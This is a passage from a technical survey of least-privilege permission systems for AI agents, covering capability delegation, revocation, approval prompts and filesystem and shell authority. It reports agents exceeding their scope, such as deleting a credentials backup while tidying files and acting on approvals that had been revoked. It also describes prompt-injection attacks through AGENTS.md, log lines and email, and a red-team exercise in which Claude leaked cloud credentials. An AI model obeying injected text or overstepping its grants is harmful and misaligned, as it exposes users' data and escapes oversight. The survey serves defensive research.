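| One fixed policy for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all its agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The model still attempted the injected action in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs. In 27 of those runs it tried more than once, which probably accounts for some of the extra time. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit and raised the mean, while the median was 208 seconds.

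All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`. The orchestrator, which requests the sub-agents' capabilities, normally reads this file. Bouras and colleagues explain that an attack can succeed if a grant is wider than the subtask needs, or if the injected text influences the subtask so that the sub-agent receives the capability the attacker wants. In both cases the task ceiling permits the action, so the derive rule allows it. A designer could reduce this risk by having the orchestrator decide the grants before it reads any project files, much as CaMeL's privileged model finishes its plan before anything reads the data.

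The seven failed repairs had three causes. In two runs, the ceiling left out the write access that the repair needed. In two more, the runner worked out the correct edit but nobody passed it to the patcher. In the other three, the tests were passing by the end but the run had timed out.

The drop from 33 attacks to 3 is large enough to matter, but it was measured with only one inexpensive model on five tiny repairs. A stronger model would probably attempt fewer injected actions to begin with. Larger jobs, such as moving a project to new libraries, would probably run into missing permissions more often.

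### Longer chains of agents

A sub-agent may delegate part of its work again. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, gives the rule for chains of skills, which are third-party packages of code or instructions that add an ability to an agent. If skill s₁ calls s₂, which calls s₃, and so on to sₖ, then

Cap(sₖ) ⊆ Cap(sₖ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ Cap(s₁)

where Cap(s) is the set of capabilities that s declares. The proof is a one-line induction, because Bhardwaj's definition of delegation already requires Cap(child) ⊆ Cap(parent) at every step. The result is therefore only as good as the software that enforces each step. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, analyses a skill's code before installation and compares the access it finds with what the skill declares. Bhardwaj leaves the sandbox that would enforce the limits at run time to future work. The capabilities are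 also coarse. Reading any file takes the same "filesystem, read" capability, so a skill that needs one file gets them all, and the chain rule still holds.

Other systems enforce narrowing while the agents run, but they differ in how they handle a request for too much authority. Suppose a parent may write only to `src/`, and a sub-agent is set to receive write access to the whole project. CapScope drops that capability, so the sub-agent can't write at all. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the infrastructure intersects the parent's scope with the scope for the sub-agent's role, which leaves write access to `src/`. AgentCap, the system from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, treats the whole request as malformed.

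AgentCap's agents sign each delegation. Before a call, the verifier works back from the last agent in the chain to the policy engine that issued the first token. At each step it checks that the signature is valid, that the grant is no wider than its parent, and that it has not been revoked. The verifier never reuses the result of an earlier check, so revoking one link disables every grant below it.

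Delegation can follow all these rules and still grant far too much authority, because a parent agent may pass on everything it has. Veski and colleagues make this point about macaroons, which can't indicate which rights a task needs.

Narrowing each agent's grant also doesn't limit what the agents can do in total. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a task allows one purchase, but two agents with a limit of one each can together buy two items. An object-capability language avoids this if both agents hold references to the same object. The write-once wrapper, for example, has a single `used` variable, so after either holder saves a summary, the other's call fails. Separate tokens share no such variable, so a service has to keep the count and, before a purchase goes ahead, reserve it for one agent. The infrastructure in *Bounded Agents* tracks six totals of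 this kind, including irreversible effects and computing cost.

### Authority that outlives its purpose

CapScope gives each sub-agent a fixed set of capabilities but has no rule for taking one back partway through a task. A programming agent may need a file for five minutes of a two-hour task. If it can still write to the file afterwards, text it reads in the second hour can cause it to misuse that access. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a monitor that grants access for one subtask and then withdraws it.

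Portico works from a contract, written before the task, which lists the agent's initial access, the further access it may request, and the events that end each grant. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`:

| Agent's action or event | Portico's response |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md` | Refuses, because the contract never allows it |
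| The agent requests access to `src/serialization.py` | Creates one handle for reading and one for writing |
| The agent reads and edits the file through the handles | Allows both |
| The tests pass | Closes the grant and removes the handles from the agent's tools |
| The agent tries an old handle again | Refuses |

A request produces handles but does not itself open a file. The handles work until the grant closes. If the agent needs the file again, a trusted event has to justify a new grant with new handles, and the old handles remain invalid. Trusted events include a test run that Portico itself started, a change of phase in the workflow software, and a decision by an authenticated person. The model can't close or extend a grant by writing that it has finished.

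This is close to Redell's caretaker, with Portico controlling revocation. It keeps designation and authority together better than CapScope does, because the read and write tools take a handle instead of a path. The agent can still mention `src/serialization.py` after the grant closes, but the name gives it no access. The agent keeps what it has already read, as it would with a membrane.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never closed them. Both did equally well on the tasks. Afterwards, the agent tried to reread a file it no longer needed. Portico rejected all 10 attempts, and the other version permitted all 10. In six other cases, a live model received an injected instruction to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter the Git repository or contact a server. Portico blocked all six actions,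 and the non-revoking version carried them out. These results confirm that Portico's revocation works as designed, but they don't show how often attackers would find such an opening in practice.

Closing grants can stop an agent from finishing its task. In a supplementary test on real Python projects, Portico completed 31 of 42 tasks, while a version that didn't revoke grants completed all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or gave no way to renew it, and sometimes the model didn't request a new one. In a larger set of artificial tasks, Portico completed 161 of 185, compared with 180 for a fixed list of allowed actions. Without any way to request more access, Portico completed 21%.

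### Calls already under way

Portico handles one request at a time, so a grant can't close between the check on a call and the call itself. But many harnesses run several calls at once. Suppose the monitor approves an email at 10:00:00, the lawyer withdraws her permission at 10:00:01, and the email leaves at 10:00:02. The check was correct when the monitor made it, but the email goes out without permission. Santos-Grueiro's two remedies are to force every call and revocation into a single order, or to check the handle again immediately before the call takes effect.

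*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), also by Santos-Grueiro, examines this gap in current software. LangChain's approval feature and the toolkit for OpenHands, a programming agent, both run an approved call without checking whether the approval still stands. To find out whether models would notice the problem themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave them tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through. The prompt told them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table gives the runs in which they went ahead anyway:

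| Model | Without a notice of the change | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

The figures for Fable exclude runs that its provider refused to answer. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent's ordinary tools couldn't reveal the change. In the 14 runs where they could, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9. A strong model will usually comply with a revocation it is told about, but it can't be relied on to check for one.

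The service that carries out the action should therefore check the approval in the same indivisible step as the action. It also has to require that a single approval meet every condition. Suppose the lawyer approves the first draft of her summary for sending, then approves a second draft but withdraws that second approval. If the software checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval names the current draft, both checks pass, and it sends a draft she no longer approves. Santos-Grueiro's proofs, checked by the proof assistant Lean, show that requiring one complete, current approval prevents this, provided the services issue approvals honestly and every write goes through the check.

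An indivisible check is harder when one service holds the approval and another holds the resource. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the first service issues a reservation that covers one exact action, works once and soon expires. The second service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. If the lawyer withdraws her approval in the meantime, the reservation still works until it expires. A shorter expiry reduces this period but also makes legitimate actions more likely to fail.

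Work that an agent has already passed on is harder to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a remote worker that serves two tasks, A and B. Task A puts a message in the worker's queue. The controller then cancels A, revokes its token and detects that its process has exited, but the worker can still act on the message. Shutting down the worker would prevent that but also stop B's legitimate work.

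In Zhu and Wang's protocol, every service involved stops accepting actions under A's grant and accounts for those it had already accepted. The worker may continue only with work that B's grant supports by itself. The protocol then reports that A's authority has ended, that it hasn't, or that its status can't be determined. If an outside service can't confirm its state, the status remains undetermined however long the controller waits. The prototype gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, none of which used a real outside provider.

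*Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard, in which a sub-agent's credentials expire soon after its parent stops running. This covers cases where the parent crashes or is forgotten, but the sub-agent can still act until its credentials expire.

### Agents that change during a grant

An agent that runs for weeks may store new memories, install tools and create sub-agents under a permission its user gave at the start. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhaoxi Zhang and Xiaomei Zhang prove that, if four premises hold, such changes can't extend the agent's effects beyond what users granted.

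Let B be the ceiling that a user sets, and Pₜ the authority in force at time t. Sₜ is the state of the agent and its surroundings, including its memory and tools. For an action aₜ, Req(aₜ) is the set of effects that the monitor understands the action to request, and Eff(Sₜ, aₜ) is the set of effects it really has. The premises are:

1. Every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor admitted.
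2. No action does more than the monitor understood it to request: Eff(Sₜ, aₜ) ⊆ Req(aₜ).
3. All authority in force, including any that agents have delegated, lies within a ceiling that a user set.
4. The agent can't alter the monitor.

The monitor admits an action only if Req(aₜ) ⊆ Pₜ. Putting the second premise, this rule and the third premise together gives

Eff(Sₜ, aₜ) ⊆ Req(aₜ) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

The first premise implies that this covers every protected effect, which completes the proof. In their appendix, Zhang and Zhang derive the third premise from two simpler conditions: the monitor reduces every proposed increase in authority to its overlap with B, and every delegation narrows authority.

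This proof limits effects directly rather than by induction on the reference graph, so it also works for systems that hold no references. The agent's state appears only in the second premise, so a new memory or tool can break the guarantee only if it gives an action effects the monitor doesn't account for, or lets the agent bypass or tamper with the monitor.

Zhang and Zhang give an example of the first kind. A harness loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs its tests with the output directed to an outside server. The monitor receives a request for a local test run and allows it because the grant covers it. Each run sends out more data, even though the monitor applies its rule correctly.

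Since the theorem doesn't limit information flows, an agent could still read the lease under one grant and email its contents to Ben under another. The theorem also doesn't establish that an action serves the user's purpose, or that the user would still trust the agent after it changes. To address the last problem, Zhang and Zhang add a list of the kinds of change that leave a grant in force. Any other change, such as switching model providers, suspends the grant even if the agent's possible effects remain the same.

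Zhang and Zhang also consider agents that earn more authority through good performance. An agent's authority can rise towards B as it passes tests, but if the agent can produce the evidence itself, so can an attacker who controls it, and the guaranteed limit is still B. A tighter limit requires evidence the agent can't produce, such as a person's signature. Zhang and Zhang ran no experiments, so nobody knows how often real changes would suspend a grant unnecessarily.

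### Which premises an engineer can check

| Premise | What an engineer can check | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor sees every effect | Each tool call goes through the check | Programs that a permitted command starts have no other route to files or the network |
| No action exceeds its request | The file tools resolve `..` and links before comparing paths | Shell commands and remote services do only what the monitor expects |
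| Authority stays within a ceiling | The code that compares a new grant with its parent | Very little |
| The agent can't alter the monitor | The monitor runs under a separate account, and its files are closed to the agent | The operating system keeps the two accounts apart |
| Revocation takes effect (needed for Portico, not for the theorem) | The company's own services check the grant in the same step as the write | Outside services stop when told to and report accurately |

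Narrowing is the easiest premise to check because a reviewer can read and test CapScope's comparison code in isolation. That code compares path prefixes and lists of permitted commands.

The second premise is the weakest. Zhang and Zhang point out that no algorithm can work out everything a series of permitted actions might achieve if those actions include running arbitrary programs. An engineer can still make the premise true by running each command in a sandbox and counting everything the sandbox allows as part of the request. The monitor must then refuse any command whose sandbox allows more than the grant covers.

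CapScope's own example needs such a sandbox. The attacker plants a test file that prints a notice, hoping a model will respond by editing `src/auth/keys.py`. But `pytest` executes the test file, and without a sandbox the file's code runs with the developer's rights. The attacker could therefore skip the notice and have the test file write the key directly.

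## Who decides how little authority a task needs?

Zhang and Zhang's theorem guarantees that an agent's effects stay within a ceiling B, but it does not determine what B should be. If the lawyer sets B to her whole disk, the theorem still holds but protects almost nothing. The other guarantees also depend on an initial grant of authority. The reference graph starts with whatever the launcher hands out, and seL4's integrity proof assumes a policy that somebody wrote.

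A plain-language request rarely specifies all the authority it requires. "Summarise `contracts/lease.txt` and save the result as `summaries/lease.md`" comes close, because it names both files and clearly needs no web access. But if the request is "Find out why the booking service is slow", an engineer might start with the service's logs, see that most of the time goes on database queries, check the database's settings, and discover that a backup job on another machine is holding a lock. Nobody could have known in advance to list that machine's logs. It's also unclear from the request whether the agent may restart anything.

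Agents tend to fill such gaps by guessing. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a request to tidy a directory of five files, two of which were rubbish. Three of the four agents tested also deleted `.env.old`, a backup of credentials, though no attacker was involved. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of underspecified requests, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

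### Tasks with no smallest grant

Least authority also assumes that each task has a single smallest grant of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this against Microsoft's and Google's tables of the permissions that authorise each operation. Let A(F) be the operations that a set of permissions F allows, and let a task T be the set of operations it needs. F is sufficient for T if T ⊆ A(F), and minimal if no sufficient set allows only some of the operations in A(F). A task can have several minimal grants, each allowing something the others don't.

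This happened for about 30% to 33% of the tasks Xu generated for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's email, files and administration, and for 3.2% of those based on Google's resources. For example, two Google permissions are minimal for reading the description of a project in BigQuery, a data warehouse:

| Permission | Methods allowed | Services reached | Allows changes |
|---|---|---|---|
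| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | Yes |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | No |

The first grants less authority if the owner fears damage to many services, and the second grants less if she fears any change at all. A single privilege score can hide this choice. Microsoft's four-level scale gives the same level to two permissions that are each enough for the same task, though one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The tasks came from the structure of the tables, not from agents' real work, so rates in practice may differ.

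### Choosing a file as a way of granting it

Capability designers call a trusted file dialog like CapDesk's a powerbox. It holds the user's authority over all her files, while the application starts with none. When the application requests a file, the powerbox displays the choices and passes on a reference to the one she clicks, so the application can't choose for her.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, does something similar with folders. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent's code runs in a virtual machine with access to the folder the user selects and the product's settings folder, but no other files on the computer. Cowork can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The lawyer could share only the lease by copying it into a new folder and selecting that folder. If she selects `contracts` instead, the agent gets all 40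 contracts. Tool servers on her computer run outside the virtual machine, so her choice of folder doesn't limit them.

A powerbox works for the lease because the lawyer already knows which file she means. The person asking about the booking service doesn't know that the backup machine matters, and would have to solve much of the problem to know which logs to choose.

### Approval prompts and the people who answer them

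Many products reverse the roles, so that the agent picks the resource and the user confirms. The user no longer has to know where to look, but an attacker may have manipulated the agent's choice.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic reported an approval rate of about 93% in May 2026, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) put it at 97% in August. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual,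 but the decline during a session fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many.

Many users also turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had used the mode that skips them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier judges each call. The classifier did much better than the testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands. But it doesn't reduce the agent's authority, so the agent can still carry out whatever the classifier misses.

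Users may pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes Plan Mode, where the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent starts. Users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They presumably rejected some plans for being bad rather than dangerous, so the difference doesn't measure how well people spot danger. A sandbox can also reduce the number of decisions. When Claude Code let the agent write freely inside its workspace and blocked the network by default, permission prompts fell by 84%.

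### Templates written in advance

An organisation that runs the same job every night can decide once what the job needs. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 proposal from the internet company Cloudflare, builds on this. A person writes a template for each kind of task, such as permission to read three named tables and post to one channel. When a task starts, the system keeps only the permissions in the template that both whoever started the task and the agent service already have, then applies the resource owners' policies. The result is the most authority the task can have. The agent's authority may shrink during the task, for instance after it reads protected data, but can't grow. Work that needs more authority has to start again as a newly authorised task.

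Silverlock acknowledges the old problem that "someone has to decide what 'least' means", and that policy owners may grant too much to avoid support tickets. It proposes reviewing templates against logs. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system suggests removing it. If refusals of a permission repeatedly coincide with failed work, the system may suggest adding it. A person decides whether to accept each suggestion, and changes apply only to later tasks. Both signals can mislead, because an unused permission may cover a rare recovery procedure, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

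The proposal describes an architecture but reports no measurements. A template is plausible for its worked example, a nightly comparison of financial ledgers. But a template for "find out why a service is slow" would have to cover every likely cause or leave some out.

### Asking a model what the request needs

A model can propose a separate grant for each request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations settled for role-based permissions only because nobody could set up an employee's access separately for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute its permissions when it assigns the work. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, limits permissions to individual operations, so a request to send Bob $100 would authorise only that transfer.

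*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* uses 120 terminal tasks to test whether models can say which files an agent should be able to read, write or execute. Frontier models left out permissions the work needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones, according to the summary in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026). Telling a model to be more cautious might therefore cause more failures without removing the dangerous grants. CapScope, which also relies on a model's prediction, lost two repairs because the ceiling left out a necessary write permission.

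Choosing from a list is easier. Xu offered six frontier models lists of sufficient grants, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures, which count operations, writes, services reached and administrative powers.

### How MiniScope computes permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, leave the model out of this calculation. Services such as Gmail already group their methods under OAuth scopes, the permissions that a user sees when she connects an application to her account. MiniScope reads the public documentation and ranks one scope above another if it allows all the same methods and more. It then handles a request in four steps:

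1. The agent submits a plan, which lists the methods it intends to call.
2. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call, counting any scopes the user has already granted.
3. If the plan needs new scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
4. A checker compares each call with the granted scopes and adds the user's real credentials only if the call passes.

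The solver sets xᵥ to 1 if it selects scope v and to 0 if it doesn't. It minimises

Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

subject to at least one selected scope covering each call. The cost of a scope depends on how many methods it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately wouldn't always work. Suppose scope P allows call 1 and two other methods, Q allows call 2 and two different ones, and R allows both calls and two others. Choosing P and Q opens six methods, while R opens four.

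Zhu and colleagues generated test requests for ten real applications and compared MiniScope with three other agents: one with no controls, one that asked for approval for each method, and one that had a language model choose the scopes. The language model matched MiniScope's answer in 70% to 83% of cases with commercial models from 2025 and in 20% to 34% with open ones. It did worst where scopes formed deep hierarchies, as in Google Calendar. This scoring assumes that MiniScope's solution is correct, but that solution depends on its rule for comparing permissions. A rule that counts methods would prefer `bigquery` to the read-only permission in Xu's example, although only `bigquery` allows changes.

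MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time, not counting the time users take to answer prompts. Tasks across several applications took 5.2 seconds with MiniScope, 4.9 seconds without it, and 20.5 seconds when a language model chose the scopes. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, which involved no real users, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the simulated user. One simulated user faced a quarter as many prompts as with approval by method.

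The solver also found excess permissions in six of nine connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered for outside services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, advertised only the ability to read email but requested permission to change and delete it.

### Haven and what a tool's code does

MiniScope relies on each method doing what its documentation says. Haven, a prototype from Brown University, checks the tool's code instead. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described as only writing a file but also sends usage statistics over the network. An analyser goes through every path in the code and lists the tool's possible effects, here a file write and a network write. The user's software compares this list with a policy before allowing a call.

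The analyser can't determine in advance which file a call will name, so on its own it would have to reject any file-writing tool that a policy limits to one folder. Tool developers therefore wrap each such operation in a small sandbox, which receives the limits for that call. The analyser confirms that every such operation has a sandbox and that the code can't alter the limits.

Adam and colleagues replayed three recorded sessions, each in a harmless version and one with an unwanted effect:

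| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six replays demonstrate the idea but give little evidence of how often it would work, and Adam and colleagues didn't measure the overhead. The prototype covers only tools written in Rust, and a remote server would also have to prove that it runs the code the analyser examined. Haven determines what a tool can do, but it relies on an existing policy to define what the task needs, and in these tests the correct policies came from outside the system.

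### Measuring excess authority

Benchmarks usually report how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. Neither figure counts a dangerous call that a defence would have allowed but the agent happened not to make. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measure this by offering a defence many calls that a task doesn't need. Each has a weight w from 1, for a harmless read, to 27, for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. The score, called over-privilege leakage, is

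(sum of w for unneeded calls allowed) / (sum of w for all unneeded calls)

Suppose the unneeded calls are ten harmless reads and one payment to a stranger. A defence that allows the reads but blocks the payment scores 10/37, or 27%, while one that blocks the reads but allows the payment scores 27/37, or 73%. A second score measures the share of necessary calls that the defence allows, because a defence could otherwise score perfectly by refusing everything.

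Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including CaMeL and Claude Code's auto mode. Two had almost equal leakage, less than 0.009 apart, but the tighter one completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks. So a tight grant doesn't have to make an agent less useful, at least on AgentDojo, where the tasks are short and have known solutions.

### The case for granting access on demand

Longer jobs provide better evidence for the view that narrow grants make agents useless. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 terminal tasks, first with full access and then under a strict policy with a limited list of network addresses, a mostly read-only filesystem and no administrator rights. Under the strict policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Seven tasks became impossible, and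 another 32 could be done only by a different method from the benchmark's own solution.

The policy was the same for every task, so these losses don't show how many points agents would lose if their authority were well fitted to each task. The agents also received no description of the policy and had no way to request an exception. For GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Codex, removing administrator rights alone accounted for about 15 of the 18 points lost.

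*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that useful agents need authority that can change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly criticizes sandboxes because someone has to configure each new capability. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed. For the slow service, the agent would start with the service's logs and ask for the database settings once the logs pointed to the database. Requesting permissions step by step needn't add up to more authority. In Xu's tests on 23,448 Google workflows, it ended with a minimal grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

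### When an attacker influences the request

Those workflows had no attacker. An agent that asks for access as it works bases its requests on what it has read, and anyone who can send a request to the booking service may be able to put text in the service's logs. An attacker could add a line blaming the delays on an expired key and recommending a check of the file where the company keeps its keys. The agent would then ask to read that file and give a plausible reason.

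MiniScope doesn't remove this problem. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the user asks for a reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. The solver correctly computes that the least permission for this plan is full access to Gmail, and MiniScope asks the user to grant it. The defence works if she refuses, but it probably fails if she is as tired as Anthropic's testers. MiniScope also can't stop an attack that needs only permissions she has already granted.

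One approach is to test whether a task needs each permission requested for it. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for permissions requested by the rule files in a code repository. It runs the task in a sandbox with all the permissions, then in other sandboxes that each have one permission removed, and compares the results. This works for a repair when tests can show that it is finished. An investigation, such as finding the cause of last night's slowdown, has no such test, and the agent can't rerun the slowdown.

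Silverlock's proposal, like CapScope, instead fixes the limit on authority before the agent starts reading, so a planted line can't raise it. This assumes the original request is honest, but Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may call for more than the user intended. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A model that worked out permissions from that prompt would probably have allowed access to the credentials file, because the task required it. A fixed rule against reading credentials would have stopped the theft regardless of the prompt.

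For the slow service, an engineer could combine a fixed rule of this kind with access on demand:

```
from the start:    read the booking service's logs and metrics
on request:        read logs and settings of services it depends on
not in this task:  credentials, customer records, any change,
                   any outside address
```

The planted log line can now lead the agent to obtain more logs and settings, but not the keys. The agent can also find the backup job if someone has listed the backup machine as a dependency of the booking service. If the repair requires a restart, the engineer starts a second task with permission for that restart alone. She still has to judge the agent's diagnosis herself, because the planted line may have influenced it.

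## Which guarantees survive when the agent needs a filesystem and a shell?

A tool that only reads the booking service's logs has predictable effects. Programming agents usually get much broader access. They can write anywhere in a project directory and run compilers, tests and scripts through a shell. Both permissions give an agent more authority than they appear to, because other programs act on the files it writes, and a program it is allowed to start can load code from almost anywhere.

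### What a written file can cause

A file is shared mutable state. Any program with access can change it, and programs that read it later may behave differently. The change has little effect if a program only displays the file, but if the program treats the file as settings or code, whoever wrote the file controls what the program does with its own rights.

A shared directory connects the agent to every program that reads it, so the agent's authority grows with each reader while its permissions stay the same. This doesn't contradict the non-amplification proof, since the agent gains no references. But the proof starts from separate groups of objects, and the agent and these programs are already connected.

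To work out how far a write grant reaches, let W be the set of files the agent can write. For each program p that reads a file f, let I(p, f) be the effects that the contents of f can make p cause. The grant then gives the agent authority over

writes to W ∪ ⋃ I(p, f), for every f in W and every p that reads f

If p runs f as code, I(p, f) is everything p can do. If that includes writing to files outside W, a reviewer has to add those files to W and repeat the calculation until there are no more to add.

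Suppose the lawyer sends her summaries to clients with a small program kept in a directory called `letters`. She gives the agent write access to the directory so that it can tidy the layout:

| File in `letters` | Who or what reads it later | What the agent can cause by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| `wording.txt` | The clients | A misleading letter |
| `recipients.csv` | A mailing program that can write to any client | A letter to the wrong client |
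| `build.py` | Python, under the lawyer's account | Anything her account can do |
| The editor's settings for this folder | Her text editor, which runs commands listed there | Anything her account can do |

With handles alone, the agent's tools could reach two files, the lease and the summary. The only addition to the reference graph now is the contents of `letters`. But once the lawyer runs `build.py` or opens the folder in her editor, the agent can affect all 65 of her contracts and summaries, the rest of her disk and anything she can contact over the network, even if it never runs a program itself.

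Claude Code had a flaw of this kind. Anthropic explains that a project's settings file can define a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically. Claude Code used to read this file before asking the user whether she trusted the folder, so a stranger's hook could run as soon as she opened a downloaded project. Claude Code now waits for her answer.

An agent's memory can have the same effect as a settings file. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, Microsoft, 2026) describes Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services for a team. If the team's members all share one memory, a user with few rights can store an instruction that the agent later follows in an administrator's session.

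A reviewer will also struggle to list every program that might read a file. Commey (2026) points out in *Names Are Not Objects* that some tools recognise a special directory by the files inside it, whatever its name. A new editor extension could start treating an old, harmless file as settings. Commey tested eight attacks that leave a file for a tool outside the sandbox to run. All eight worked against a set-up that had a list of allowed tools and a sandbox around each command, modelled on current products. Commey's system, ZTAC, blocked three and held five for a person to review.

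Another approach is to have the user's other programs keep reading the old files until she accepts the agent's changes. In *Steerability via constraints* (2026), the agent can read the developer's repository but not write to it. It works on a clone, and the developer fetches the changes by hand at the end of the day. *Sandlock* (2026) captures an agent's writes in a separate copy, which the user can later commit or discard. The protection ends when she accepts the changes, so she has to inspect them before she runs anything that depends on them.

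### Names, handles and the gap between them

The lawyer can't reliably protect `build.py` and the editor's settings with rules that forbid writing to those names, because one file can have many names. The path `letters/../contracts/lease.txt` starts in `letters` and leads out of it. A symbolic link inside `letters` can point to any file on the disk. A hard link is a second, equally valid name for a file. On a Mac's default filesystem, `.ENV` and `.env` are the same file.

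A checker should therefore resolve a path to the file it leads to before comparing it with a rule. Anthropic gives this warning about the folders that users share with Cowork, since a link in an approved folder may lead outside it. Even so, the path may lead somewhere else by the time the program uses it:

```
# By name: the system looks up the path twice
if allowed(resolve("letters/notes.txt")):
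    text = open("letters/notes.txt").read()

# By handle: the system looks it up once
f = letters.open("notes.txt")
if allowed(f):
    text = f.read()
```

In the first version, another process could replace `notes.txt` with a link after the check and before `open`, so the program would read a file it had not checked. In the second version, the program checks the file it has already opened. Renaming or replacing `notes.txt` makes no difference, because the handle still refers to the same file. `letters.open` must itself keep lookups inside the directory, as Capsicum and WASI do.

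ZTAC similarly requires the agent to send every request for a file, program or network connection to a broker, a trusted process that decides whether to allow it. To open a file, the broker starts from a handle on the workspace and follows the path one name at a time, refusing any link it meets. It then confirms that it has reached the file it approved. ZTAC also forbids the programs it starts from creating other processes, so none can remain in the background to swap files. A swap succeeded in all 10 trials when both defences were removed, but in none when either was in place.

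Human approvals can go out of date in the same way. In an early version of ZTAC, a reviewer could approve reading a test certificate through a link, and the agent could then point the link at a file of passwords and use the same approval to read it. Commey fixed this by tying each approval to the file itself. Seven of the eight flaws Commey found in ZTAC during development were mismatches between a name and the thing it stood for. ZTAC is designed to prevent such mismatches, so developers for whom path checks are only a small part of the work should expect to miss some.

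A directory handle can limit where the agent itself reads and writes. It doesn't help with `build.py`, which is inside `letters` and which the agent is allowed to change.

### Permission to run a program

A rule that lets an agent run `python` lets it run any Python script. A package manager downloads other people's code and may run the installation scripts that come with it. A test suite loads the project's own modules, so an agent that can edit the project and run `pytest` can run any code. In each case the rule controls which program the agent starts, but the effects depend on the files that program loads.

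*Authority Is Not a String* accepts that CapScope still needs a process sandbox for this reason. CapScope's read limits also apply only to the dedicated file-reading tool. Its command tool allows search programs such as `grep`, which can read files outside the agent's permitted folders. The test runner's permission to read only `tests/` therefore doesn't limit what it can read through the shell.

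Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, encountered the problem in a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of its files contained unpublished or licensed models. The compiler had to read them to build the program, but their contents weren't supposed to reach the agent, whose transcript left the machine. While Hardy's compiler could write to a file that its customer couldn't, the risk here was that a compiler would read files on behalf of an agent that wasn't allowed to read them.

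Roy listed 15 routes by which the text could reach the agent and compared them with the harness's two main controls:

| Control that would refuse the read | Routes |
|---|---|
| Both the permission rules and the sandbox | 2 |
| The sandbox only | 7 |
| The permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

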